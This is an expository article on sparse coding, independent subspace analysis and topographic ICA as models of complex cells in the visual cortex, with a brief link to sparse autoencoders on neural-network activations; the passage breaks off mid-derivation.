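# Subspace, topographic and complex-valued sparse coding: multidimensional features in images and in neural networks

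## What does it mean for an image feature to have more than one dimension?

Sparse coding describes data as a weighted sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Vision scientists took it up in the 1990s to study small patches of photographs. In this work, each dictionary item, or atom, is a small image pattern, such as a short bar at one angle, and a single number, its coefficient, gives the strength of that pattern in the patch. One number is too few for some of the structure in images. An edge, for example, has both a contrast and a position, which vary separately. Independent subspace analysis, topographic independent component analysis and complex-valued sparse coding extend the method by giving each feature several coefficients. The features these models learn from photographs resemble complex cells, a class of neurons in the visual cortex.

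### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Write $I(x,y)$ for the brightness of an image patch at the pixel $(x,y)$, $b_i$ for the atoms and $s_i$ for their coefficients. Sparse coding assumes that

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i s_i\, b_i(x,y).$$

Every image uses the same atoms with different coefficients. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned the atoms from data by minimizing an objective with two terms. The first is the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that rises when activity spreads over many coefficients. They tried several penalties, with similar results. The simplest is the sum of absolute values, $\lambda \sum_i |s_i|$, called the L1 penalty. For each patch, the algorithm holds the atoms fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize the objective. It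 then adjusts the atoms to reduce the average objective over many patches.

They trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the atoms became small striped patterns, confined to one part of the patch, with one orientation and one range of spatial scales. Neurons called simple cells, in the primary visual cortex, have these three properties too. The atoms covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average, which roughly agrees with about 1.5 for the cells. The result attracted so much attention because the cost function has no terms for edges or neurons.

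The penalty also has a reading in terms of probability. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, write it as a prior, a statement of which coefficients to expect before seeing the image:

$$P(s) = \prod_i \frac{1}{Z_i}\, e^{-\lambda |s_i|}.$$

Each factor has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so a coefficient is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the coefficients are independent, and the trouble with moving edges starts with this assumption.

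If the reconstruction is exact and there are no more atoms than pixels, this model is equivalent to independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds linear filters $w_i$ whose outputs, $s_i = \sum_{x,y} w_i(x,y) I(x,y)$, are as statistically independent as possible. Independence is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation, because if two outputs are independent, knowing one gives no information about the other, including its size. In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer cite a comparison by van Hateren and van der Schaaf, who found that ICA filters matched recordings from single neurons in macaque cortex well for most of the parameters.

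Both methods usually begin with whitening, which rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In raw photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, and coarse patterns vary much more than fine ones. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, factor the covariance matrix of the data as $U \Lambda U^T$, with the principal directions in $U$ and their variances in $\Lambda$, and then replace each data vector $x$ by $\Lambda^{-1/2} U^T x$. For Gaussian data, this produces independent coordinates. For other data, some dependence can remain, and ICA can then only rotate the axes, because any other linear change would bring back correlations or unequal variances.

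### Simple cells, complex cells and the energy model

Hubel and Wiesel divided the neurons of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision, into simple and complex cells. Both types prefer edges of one orientation. A simple cell has fixed zones where light excites it and others where light inhibits it, so one linear filter is a reasonable first description of it. A complex cell has no such fixed zones and responds to edges of its preferred orientation anywhere within a small region.

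A single linear filter cannot respond steadily to a pattern that shifts position. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) explains why with a grating, a regular pattern of stripes. The filter's output depends on how well its own stripes line up with those of the grating. If the grating slides by half a period, light and dark change places and an output of $+r$ becomes $-r$. Somewhere in between, the output passes through zero, although the grating is still in full view.

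The energy model gets round this with two filters. Rajan and Bialek (2018), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, build it from Gabor patches, which are waves under a bell-shaped window. For still images, with $G(x,y)$ as the window, the filters are

$$F_1 = \cos(kx)\,G(x,y), \qquad F_2 = \sin(kx)\,G(x,y),$$

and the model cell responds to the sum of their squared outputs. Two filters alike in orientation and frequency whose phases differ by 90 degrees form a quadrature pair. When the stripes line up badly with one filter of the pair, they line up well with the other, and the sum of squares stays level. ("Energy" is a term from signal processing here and has little to do with physics.) The recipe is still in use: Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells*, models complex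 cells by squaring and summing the responses of idealized simple cells.

Rajan and Bialek point out that a complex cell intuitively detects one feature, but describing the cell by linear projections of the stimulus requires more than one projection. A single feature can therefore have more than one dimension. A two-dimensional image feature is one thing that is present or absent, but it takes two numbers to say how strong it is and which version of it is there.

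Olshausen and Field end their paper by listing what their method had yet to explain, including the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway. They ask whether the statistical dependencies that remain in natural images could account for these responses.

### An edge that moves

Take a patch in which an edge has contrast $A$ and position $p$, with $p$ measured as a phase, so that 360 degrees is one full period of the filters. A real edge contains many spatial frequencies, but the pair picks up only one band of them, and within that band the edge looks much like a wave under the window. School trigonometry then gives

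$$A\cos(kx - p) = (A\cos p)\cos(kx) + (A\sin p)\sin(kx).$$

When the atoms are the quadrature pair, their coefficients are $s_1 = A\cos p$ and $s_2 = A\sin p$. As the edge slides along, the point $(s_1, s_2)$ moves around a circle of radius $A$. Each coefficient swings between $A$ and $-A$, even though the contrast stays the same. The length of the vector $(s_1, s_2)$ is the feature's amplitude, and its angle is the feature's phase.

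Suppose that all positions are equally likely, whatever the contrast. Then both coefficients average zero, and so does their product, because $\cos p \sin p = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2p$ is positive as often as it is negative. The coefficients are therefore uncorrelated, but they are strongly dependent. At a known contrast, $s_1^2 + s_2^2 = A^2$, so $s_1$ determines $s_2$ up to its sign. For example, $s_2$ must be zero when $s_1 = A$, and either $A$ or $-A$ when $s_1 = 0$.

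The table below compares the L1 penalty with the group norm of the pair, which is the length of the coefficient vector, $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. All entries are multiples of $A$.

| Phase $p$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum of absolute values | Group norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
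| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the same edge at the same contrast, the L1 penalty is 41% larger when the edge lies halfway between the two atoms than when it matches one of them. Averaged over all positions, it is 27% larger than at a match. A group norm gives the same penalty at every position.

Olshausen and Field noted that the sparsity penalty is larger for an activity vector that points between two axes than for an equally long one that lies along an axis. They saw this as an advantage because it pushes a code towards few active atoms. That preference is right when the two atoms represent unrelated patterns, but wrong when they are halves of one feature.

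The extra L1 penalty on edges whose phase lies between the two atoms also distorts the inferred coefficients. Suppose the atoms are orthogonal and of unit length, and the coefficients minimize half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. The L1 penalty then reduces the absolute value of each coefficient by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $A = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an edge at 22.5 degrees has coefficients (0.92, 0.38) before this shrinkage and (0.72, 0.18) after it, which corresponds to a phase of about 14 degrees. An edge at 10 degrees loses its smaller coefficient altogether, so its phase becomes exactly zero. Both edges move towards the nearest atom. The group norm shortens the vector from 1 to 0.8 without changing its angle, so the contrast is too low but the position is right.

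Adding atoms is another way to avoid the extra penalty. An overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than the data has dimensions, has room for an extra atom at 45 degrees, and for others at 22.5 and 67.5. The penalty at each position is then close to $A$ again. But the position is now implicit in the choice of atom rather than given as a number in the code, and the dictionary does not record that the atoms belong together.

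### Circular symmetry, and why independence fails

The example assumed that every phase is equally likely and that phase and contrast are unrelated. Photographs seem to fit both assumptions. Olshausen and colleagues credit Zetzsche and colleagues with observing that the responses of Gabor filters in quadrature have a joint distribution that is circularly symmetric but sparse. In a plot of $s_1$ against $s_2$ for many patches, the contours of the cloud are circles. The cloud has a tall peak in the middle, because most patches contain no edge of this kind, and long tails in every direction. Lyu and Simoncelli trace the finding to a 1990 paper by Wegmann and Zetzsche.

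Zetzsche, Krieger and Wegmann (1999), in *The Atoms of Vision*, concluded that a code with one number per linear filter fails to use some of the regularity in images, and that amplitude and phase are more efficient coordinates. They also measured how well people tell Gabor patches apart and reported that the results fit this polar organization.

The word "sparse" matters as much as the word "circular". At one fixed contrast, the two squared coefficients trade off against each other, since they sum to $A^2$. Across many photographs $A$ varies, and the covariance of the squares works out as

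$$\operatorname{cov}(s_1^2, s_2^2) = \tfrac{1}{8}E[A^4] - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(E[A^2]\right)^2,$$

where $E$ stands for the average. For a circular Gaussian the two terms cancel exactly. When $A$ is mostly small and now and then very large, the first term wins, and a large value of one coefficient makes a large value of the other more likely. Hyvärinen and colleagues work through a density proportional to $\exp(-\sqrt{3}\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2})$, which gives each coefficient unit variance. The covariance of the squares is then 2/3, although the coefficients themselves are uncorrelated.

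ICA cannot remove this dependence. A circularly symmetric density is some function $f(s_1^2 + s_2^2)$ of the squared distance from the centre. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so it leaves the density unchanged, and the coefficients are exactly as dependent after the rotation as before it. Could they have been independent all along? Independence would require the density to split into a product, $f(s_1^2 + s_2^2) = g(s_1)\,g(s_2)$. Set one coefficient to zero, then the other, then both, and substitute the results back. With $u = s_1^2$ and $v = s_2^2$, this leaves the condition

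$$f(u+v)\,f(0) = f(u)\,f(v).$$

Only an exponential, among smooth functions, turns sums into products in this way, so $f(u)$ must be proportional to $e^{-cu}$, which makes the distribution Gaussian. The two components of a circular, sparse distribution are therefore dependent however the axes are rotated. ICA run on such a pair still returns two filters, but any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would fit equally well, so the data determine only the plane.

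Lyu and Simoncelli measured the dependence between responses of one bandpass filter at neighbouring positions in photographs. For close neighbours, whitening removed roughly 20% of the dependence, and ICA removed nothing further. They then rescaled each whitened response vector, keeping its direction, so that the vectors' lengths followed the distribution they would have in Gaussian data. This nonlinear step removed nearly all of the dependence for pairs fewer than 16 pixels apart.

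These were not quadrature pairs, however, so a circular cloud can arise without quadrature. *The local low-dimensionality* (2014) describes a similar cloud for two filters at right angles in orientation when their responses are pooled over a whole image, even though the responses are strongly correlated within regions that contain oriented structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that multiplying two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance by the same random scale factor also produces a circular distribution. Circular symmetry is therefore good evidence that two coefficients share an amplitude, but weak evidence that the angle between them means anything. The angle is meaningful in a quadrature pair because the trigonometric identity ties it to the position of the edge, but for any other pair its meaning has to be shown separately.

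### Group sparsity

The remedy is to change the penalty so that it counts features instead of atoms. Divide the atoms into groups, where a group is a set of atoms that switch on and off together and span a subspace, and write $S(k)$ for the atoms in group $k$. The image is still a sum of atoms:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_k \sum_{i \in S(k)} s_i\, b_i(x,y).$$

The strength of group $k$ is its group norm, $e_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S(k)} s_i^2}$, and the penalty is the sum of these strengths:

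$$\lambda \sum_k e_k = \lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S(k)} s_i^2}.$$

Group sparsity requires that few groups be active but doesn't limit the coefficients inside an active group. If every group has a single atom, the square root of $s_i^2$ is $|s_i|$, so the penalty is the ordinary L1 penalty. With larger groups, the penalty favours sparseness only between groups. Suppose there are two groups and the coefficient vector has length 1. If all of it lies in one group, the penalty is 1. If it divides equally between the groups, the penalty is 1.41. This is the same extra penalty as in the edge example, but it now applies to using two features where one would do.

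Without the square root, the penalty would equal the squared length of the whole coefficient vector. This is the same however the activity is distributed among the groups, so the penalty would not favour few active groups over many.

In terms of probability, the penalty corresponds to a model in which groups of coefficients are independent of each other, but coefficients within a group need not be. Hyvärinen and Hoyer use a density whose logarithm falls in proportion to the group norm. Fitting this density to photographs is called independent subspace analysis.

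Group sparsity requires someone to choose the size of the groups, and the group norm treats every direction within a subspace alike. Equal treatment is harmless for a quadrature pair, since every angle corresponds to an edge at some position. Hyvärinen and colleagues also consider a larger subspace, for a detector built from templates of one shape at many locations. This subspace contains the shape at each location and, by blending neighbouring templates, at places in between. It also contains the sum of two templates from opposite corners, which is a picture of two shapes, and the group norm cannot distinguish it from a picture of one.

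The same mathematics applies to data other than photographs. At each layer, a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in its input, such as each word of a text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few atoms, which are now directions in the space of activations. Each atom has one coefficient, called a latent, and training commonly combines the squared error with an L1 penalty or some other limit on how many latents are active. Suppose a language model arranges the months of the year around a circle in that space. The months would then pose the same problem for an SAE as the moving edge, because one feature would need two coordinates and the penalty would depend on the month. Deciding whether such a circle is one feature or two separate ones that happen to lie in a plane requires a formal test. If it is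 one feature, it could be described by many atoms with one number each or by a single group with several numbers. Which description should a researcher choose, and does the older work on images help with the choice?

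## How does independent subspace analysis learn features like those of complex cells?

A group penalty helps only if the right atoms share a group. The grouping of a quadrature pair is known in advance because someone designed the pair, but independent subspace analysis (ISA) has to find such groups in photographs. The researcher chooses the number of filters per group, and ISA adjusts all the filters to make the group norms as sparse as possible. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, reported that the resulting groups behave much like complex cells. They built the method by combining existing ideas about statistical dependence and invariance.

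### Dependence inside groups, and the length of a projection

ICA cannot determine an atom's size, because doubling the atom and halving its coefficient leaves the image unchanged. The data determine only the line on which the atom lies. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, showed that ICA has a unique solution when it is stated in terms of these lines, which are one-dimensional subspaces. He then allowed the subspaces to have more dimensions, with any kind of dependence inside a subspace and none between subspaces. His example was a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Lahat, Cardoso and Messer later studied how well such a separation can perform in *Second-Order Multidimensional ICA*.

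This definition does not specify the form of the dependence inside a group. So for groups of four, a researcher would have to estimate an unknown four-dimensional density while also searching for the groups.

Kohonen (1996), in *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, trained a network whose units each represent a subspace instead of a single pattern. The strength of a feature is the length of the input's projection onto the feature's subspace, which equals the group norm $e_k$ when the filters are orthonormal. The squared distance from an input vector $z$ to the nearest combination of the group's filters is $|z|^2 - e_k^2$, so a long projection means that some combination reproduces the input well. The feature is invariant because the length does not depend on which combination it is.

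Hyvärinen and Hoyer put the two together by assuming that the density inside each group depends only on the group norm. Such a density is spherically symmetric, the higher-dimensional version of the circular clouds that quadrature filters produce. The simplest choice is

$$\log p_k = -a\Big(\sum_{i \in S(k)} s_i^2\Big)^{1/2} + c = -a\,e_k + c,$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $c$ makes the density integrate to one. A large $e_k$ is rare under this density, but less rare than under a Gaussian of the same variance.

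### From the density to a learning rule

Let $z_t$ be the $t$-th of $N$ whitened patches, and let $W$ be the square matrix whose rows are the filters $w_i$, so that the coefficients are $s = W z_t$. Since the groups are independent, their log densities add. Passing from a density over coefficients to a density over patches brings in the determinant of $W$, which accounts for stretching of the space. Apart from constants, the log-likelihood of the filters is

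$$\log L(W) = -a \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_k e_k(z_t) + N \log |\det W|.$$

In ICA, the log-determinant term stops the filters from shrinking to zero to make every output small. Whitening the data to unit variance leaves only rotations of the axes to learn, so the filters must be orthonormal and can't shrink. An orthonormal matrix has a determinant of 1 or −1, which makes the log-determinant term zero. Maximizing the likelihood then means minimizing the sum of the group norms over all patches, which is the group penalty of the previous section.

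The orthonormal filters also preserve length. For every patch, $\sum_k e_k^2 = |z_t|^2$, so learning can only move energy from one group to another. Because the mean of $e_k^2$ over patches is fixed at the number of filters in the group, reducing the mean of $e_k$ spreads out its values, with many near zero and a few large. For a group of four, the mean norm would be 1.88 if the coefficients were Gaussian and 1.79 if they followed the assumed density. Photographs give sparse norms for almost any subspace, as Hyvärinen and Hoyer point out, so the algorithm looks for the subspaces whose norms are sparsest.

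An example with two kinds of edge shows why this brings the two halves of an edge detector together. In the example, vertical and horizontal edges never occur in the same patch, and each kind has its own quadrature pair of filters. If each pair forms a group, a vertical edge of contrast $A$ at phase $p$ has a total penalty of $A$. If instead one group holds the first vertical and the first horizontal filter and the other group holds the remaining two, the same edge produces norms of $|A\cos p|$ and $|A\sin p|$. Their sum, which is also the penalty without any groups, averages $1.27A$ over all phases.

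Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the same preference through the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so pooling the energies of unrelated filters makes the total less sparse. Pooling filters that tend to be active in the same patches reduces sparsity much less. A sparse group norm is therefore a sign that the filters' squared outputs rise and fall together.

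The learning rule follows from differentiating the sum of the norms. If filter $i$ belongs to group $k$, one step of gradient descent is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \left\langle \frac{s_i}{e_k}\, z \right\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. The step usually leaves the filters slightly out of orthonormal, and a second operation repairs them:

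$$W \leftarrow (W W^T)^{-1/2}\, W.$$

This version of the repair treats all the filters alike. The algorithm repeats both operations until the filters settle.

The ratio $s_i/e_k$ lies between −1 and 1 and gives the filter's share of the group's response. In a group of one, it is the sign of $s_i$, and the rule becomes ordinary ICA with an L1 penalty. Dividing by $e_k$ also makes the group's update for a given patch equally large whether the group responds weakly or strongly. The descent step reduces all responses, and the orthonormality constraint restores the total energy, so over many repetitions the weak responses shrink and the strong ones grow. The ratio is undefined at $e_k = 0$, which is a practical reason for the slightly smoothed square root that Hyvärinen and colleagues use in their experiments.

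### What the groups learn from photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels at random from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted the mean brightness of each patch, then used principal component analysis to reduce the 256 pixel values to 160 dimensions. The 160 filters formed 40 groups of four.

The learned atoms were striped, localized patterns like those of ordinary ICA. The four atoms in each group had similar orientations, frequencies and positions but considerably different phases. Each group therefore resembles an enlarged quadrature pair, and Hyvärinen and Hoyer report that four filters tolerate shifts in position much better than two. Hoyer and Hyvärinen's *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics* provides the MATLAB code for reproducing the result.

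The difference in phase is less surprising, because the orthonormality constraint would impose it on any two filters that were otherwise alike. Two filters with the same orientation, frequency and window overlap in proportion to the cosine of their phase difference, so they can be orthogonal only if their phases are about 90 degrees apart. The constraint also allows only two such filters in the same place. The third and fourth filters in a group have to differ in some other way, and the small differences in position within each group are consistent with this.

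Even the steady response to a moving grating needs little learning. If $m$ filters respond with equal strength but have phases $\varphi_i$, their summed energy for a grating at phase $\beta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2(\beta - \varphi_i) = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(2\beta - 2\varphi_i).$$

The last sum is zero for a quadrature pair. It is not zero for four filters with random phases, but their energy typically varies by only about half its mean in either direction, whereas the energy of a single filter falls all the way to zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in a footnote that filters with random coefficients also give fairly flat phase responses once their squares are added. The result that needs explaining is that the groups are insensitive to phase but still selective for one orientation and one frequency.

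They tested for this combination in a larger experiment, using 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, reduced to 256 dimensions and fitted with 64 groups of four. For each group, they searched for the grating orientation and frequency that produced the most energy, summed over all phases. They then varied one property of the grating at a time and recorded the response. In the ten groups with the sparsest norms, the response depended clearly on orientation and frequency and much less on phase. Phase had almost no effect on some of these groups, but others remained partly selective for it, so the groups varied in how closely they matched an ideal complex cell.

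Comparing filters from the same group gave results that agreed with the tuning curves. Their preferred orientations were strongly correlated, while their phases showed no relation. The correlation in preferred frequency was harder to see because most of the filters preferred high frequencies. Across the groups, the preferred orientations covered the whole range fairly evenly.

Changing the phase of a small striped pattern looks very much like moving it slightly across its stripes, so the phase test also indicates that the group's response tolerates small shifts in position. If the pattern moves too far, it leaves the region the group covers and the response falls to zero.

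Could the groups have learned some other invariance? The mathematics certainly allows it. Let $\varphi_x$ and $\varphi_y$ be the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a round Gaussian blob. Each is a small edge detector, and the combination

$$\varphi_\alpha = \varphi_x \cos\alpha + \varphi_y \sin\alpha$$

is the same detector turned through the angle $\alpha$. A group of these two filters would respond to an edge in any orientation. Computer vision has long used such "steerable filters", and the spherical density of ISA would suit them just as well as it suits a quadrature pair. Yet Hyvärinen and colleagues find that groups fitted to natural images practically always become invariant to phase instead. This is the best evidence that the outcome comes from the photographs, since neither the likelihood nor the constraint contains a preference for phase over orientation.

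Contrast can also explain why filters are active together. A high-contrast patch raises the output of nearly every filter, so all the squared outputs are correlated to some extent, whatever the filters look like. In the larger experiment, Hyvärinen and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing each patch by a measure of its contrast before fitting the model. The squared outputs were still much more strongly correlated within groups than between them, although the correlations between groups were not zero, as the model assumes they should be.

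They also used the fitted model to generate new patches. A spherically symmetric density makes the length and the direction of the coefficient vector independent, with all directions equally likely. For a pair, with $s_1 = r\cos\theta$ and $s_2 = r\sin\theta$ and a density $f(r)$ over the plane, the probability of a small region is

$$f(r)\,ds_1\,ds_2 = f(r)\,r\,dr\,d\theta,$$

and $\theta$ does not appear on the right except in $d\theta$. In this sense ISA is a nonlinear ICA whose independent quantities are amplitudes and phases. Hyvärinen and colleagues took the group norms from real patches, drew the angles at random and added up the atoms. The results looked about as natural as patches generated by ICA, and no more so. Random angles may be part of the reason. A contour that crosses the regions of several groups ties their phases together, and a model with independent angles cannot express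 that.

### Why still images are enough

Earlier methods for learning invariance relied on movement. Kohonen's network learned filters that tolerate shifts when trained on moving or randomly displaced patterns, and other kinds of filter when the pictures rotated or zoomed. *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM* describes how different parts of the network specialize in different transformations when the input contains several. Földiák had also trained a network on sequences of transformed patterns. In these methods, the order of the data indicates which patterns are versions of the same thing, because the next pattern probably shows the same object, slightly changed.

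Hyvärinen and Hoyer removed that information by sampling patches from independently chosen places, so the patch after an edge most likely showed something else. The groups still became tolerant of shifts. An edge halfway between the phases of two filters activates both at once. Over many such patches, the filters' squared outputs are correlated, and the model can use this correlation to group them without data on moving edges. Random sampling also ensures that similar edges appear at every phase, although the patches aren't labelled as containing shifted versions of the same edge.

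The experiment showed that a model can learn features like those of complex cells without motion. Hyvärinen and Hoyer concluded that static images contain enough information to explain the properties of complex cells. But fitting a model to photographs cannot show whether the cortex uses that information. An animal that watches a moving world could also learn invariance from the order of events, so slowness, the principle that useful features change little from moment to moment, remains a serious rival explanation.

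Another advantage of ISA over the sequence methods was its explicit probability model of images. The likelihood makes it possible to compare different versions of the model on the same data, which turned out to be necessary for choosing the group size.

### Any rotation inside a group fits equally well

As with the circular pairs of the previous section, rotating the filters inside a group changes neither the group norm nor the likelihood. A rotation in four dimensions has six free angles, so under this model the data cannot determine 240 angles across the 40 groups. The order of the groups is also arbitrary.

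The filters in a group can be rotated freely, so a claim about the group based on the published figures is safe if it holds for all combinations of the filters. Hyvärinen and colleagues checked this for one four-dimensional subspace by plotting random combinations of its filters, which all looked like instances of one feature. Orientation and frequency are therefore properties of the subspace, but the exact phase of an individual filter is not. This may be one reason why they found no relation between the phases of filters in the same group.

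The freedom to choose filters within a subspace also weakens the biological interpretation. Hyvärinen and Hoyer identify the filters with simple cells and the group norm with a complex cell that collects their outputs. The model makes a definite prediction about the complex cell, since the norm doesn't depend on the choice of filters, but it doesn't predict which simple cells should exist inside the subspace. A neuron in one animal could correspond to a filter at 10 degrees and its counterpart in another animal to one at 55, and both would fit the model. Ordinary ICA is more specific about simple cells, because it recovers individual lines whenever the components are independent and not Gaussian.

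### Choices the model does not make

ISA assumes the form of the energy model, and the photographs determine only which filters each model cell combines. Squaring the filter outputs has some support, since Hyvärinen and colleagues cite experiments by Hyvärinen and Köster in which it worked better than taking absolute values. But squaring is still an assumption about the cell, and the experiment with 40 groups is not evidence for it.

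Researchers also choose the group size by hand. ISA with a group size of one is ICA, and the two models have essentially the same number of parameters, so their likelihoods can be compared fairly. Hyvärinen and colleagues report this comparison for patches of 24 by 24 pixels, with new filters learned for each group size. The likelihood rose once groups had more than one member and peaked at a group size of 32.

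The rise supports the basic claim that grouped coefficients describe photographs better than independent ones. The peak is harder to reconcile with complex cells, because the best-fitting groups are much larger than a quadrature pair, which has two members, or the groups of four in the experiments above. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against taking the best group size too seriously, because it depends heavily on the correction for contrast, and dividing each patch by its norm, as in this comparison, may be a poor correction. If contrast still links all the filters afterward, large groups will fit well for a reason that has little to do with edges.

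Larger groups also leave fewer features. The number of filters equals the number of dimensions, so a patch with 160 dimensions has room for 40 groups of 4 filters or 5 groups of 32. ISA cannot add atoms to make more groups, because its likelihood depends on computing exactly one set of coefficients for each patch, directly as $s = Wz$. In an overcomplete dictionary, many different sets would produce the same patch, and the model would need another procedure to choose among them. The matrix of atoms would also not be square, so the determinant in the likelihood would not exist.

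In these experiments, all the groups have the same size, but nothing in photographs suggests that every feature should have four dimensions. A sharp edge with one preferred position might need one, and a texture might need ten. Cardoso's general definition permits unequal groups, but the researcher still has to specify the size of each. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* lists a 2010 model by Köster and Hyvärinen that learns from images both the filters and the second-layer weights that combine their outputs.

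The boundaries between groups are equally rigid. Each filter belongs to exactly one group and is assumed to be independent of every filter in the other groups, even one that has nearly the same orientation and sits one pixel outside the group's region. Hyvärinen and colleagues measured correlations between groups, which show that this assumption doesn't hold for photographs.

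## What does topographic ICA add by letting the groups overlap?

Topographic ICA removes the rigid boundaries between the groups of independent subspace analysis (ISA). Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, arrange the filters on a grid and treat each filter's neighbourhood as a group. The neighbourhoods overlap, so every filter belongs to several groups, and two similar filters can share some of their groups but not all.

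### From separate groups to neighbourhoods

A neighbourhood function $h(i,j)$ specifies how close units $i$ and $j$ are on the grid. In the simplest version it equals 1 for a unit and its near neighbours, and 0 for all other pairs. The researcher fixes it before learning starts. With $n$ filters, $N$ whitened patches $z_t$ and coefficients $s = W z_t$, the objective to maximize is

$$\log L(W) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{n} G\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(i,j)\, s_i^2\Big) + N \log |\det W|.$$

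The inner sum is the local energy around unit $j$. The function $G$ rewards sparse local energies, and for photographs Hyvärinen and colleagues use $G(y) = -\sqrt{y}$, slightly smoothed as in ISA. The determinant term is again zero because the filters are orthonormal, so learning minimizes the sum of the neighbourhood norms, $e_j = \sqrt{\sum_i h(i,j)\, s_i^2}$.

ICA and ISA are both special cases of topographic ICA. If each neighbourhood contains only its own unit, $e_j$ is $|s_j|$ and the objective is that of ICA with an L1 penalty. If $h(i,j)$ equals 1 exactly when $i$ and $j$ belong to the same fixed group, every member of a group has the same neighbourhood, so the sum counts each group once per member. With groups of equal size, this only multiplies the objective by a constant, and the result is ISA.

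Overlap makes the penalty for splitting energy between two units rise gradually with the distance between them, rather than jump at a group boundary. In the table, the units lie on a ring with neighbourhoods of three, and the patch's coefficient vector has length 1. Each entry is the penalty when two units share the energy equally, as a multiple of the penalty when one unit has all of it.

| Distance between the two active units | Topographic ICA, neighbourhoods of three | ISA, groups of three |
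|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.14 | 1.00 or 1.41 |
| 2 steps | 1.28 | 1.00 or 1.41 |
| 3 steps or more | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In topographic ICA, the penalty for units one or two steps apart depends only on the distance between them, whereas in ISA it depends on whether a group boundary separates them.

One drawback of overlapping the groups is that the penalty depends on an edge's phase. If two neighbouring units form a quadrature pair, the penalty is 14% higher for an edge halfway between their phases than for an edge that matches one of them. This is much less than the 41% increase under the L1 penalty, but ISA has no increase. The advantage is that rotating two neighbouring filters within their plane now changes the objective, so the data constrain the individual filters more than they do in ISA.

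The learning rule differs from that of ISA in one factor. Where ISA scales a filter's update by $s_i/e_k$, topographic ICA uses

$$s_i \sum_{j} \frac{h(i,j)}{e_j},$$

which adds up the contributions of all the neighbourhoods that contain the unit. Those neighbourhoods reach beyond the unit's own, and their members have further neighbours in turn. This chain of overlaps can bring order to the whole grid, although each term in the objective is local.

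### Neighbours that share a variance

Hyvärinen and Hoyer had stated the objective directly, as a generalization of ISA. The 2001 paper derives it from an account of how the coefficients arise. Each coefficient is a product, $s_i = \sigma_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with unit variance and $\sigma_i$ sets the scale. The scales come from a further layer of variables:

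$$\sigma_i = \phi\Big(\sum_k h(i,k)\, u_k\Big).$$

Each position on the grid has its own $u_k$. These variables are independent and never negative, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If $\phi$ is increasing and most of the $u_k$ are near zero, an occasional large $u_k$ raises the scale of all the units around it, so that patch of the grid becomes active together. Given these scales, each $v_i$ separately determines the sign and size of its coefficient.

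Because the $v_i$ are independent and average zero, the coefficients are uncorrelated. Their squares have the same covariance as the squared scales:

$$\operatorname{cov}(s_i^2, s_j^2) = \operatorname{cov}(\sigma_i^2, \sigma_j^2).$$

Two units whose neighbourhoods do not overlap depend on different $u_k$, so they are independent. If the neighbourhoods overlap, Hyvärinen and colleagues argue that the covariance is positive, but they leave the general case as a conjecture. A varying scale also makes each coefficient sparser than a Gaussian, as the coefficients of photographs are.

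The model is hard to fit because the likelihood of a patch is an integral over all possible values of the unobserved $u_k$. Each $u_k$ affects several units, and each unit depends on several $u_k$, so the integral does not split into smaller ones. With 160 filters, it has 160 dimensions. Random sampling could estimate it, but would take a lot of computation at every learning step.

Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki make it tractable by choosing $\phi(y) = y^{-1/2}$, which makes the inverse of each variance a plain sum of the $u_k$. The density of the coefficients for known $u_k$ is then proportional to

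$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k u_k \sum_i h(i,k)\, s_i^2\Big) \prod_i \sqrt{\sum_k h(i,k)\, u_k}.$$

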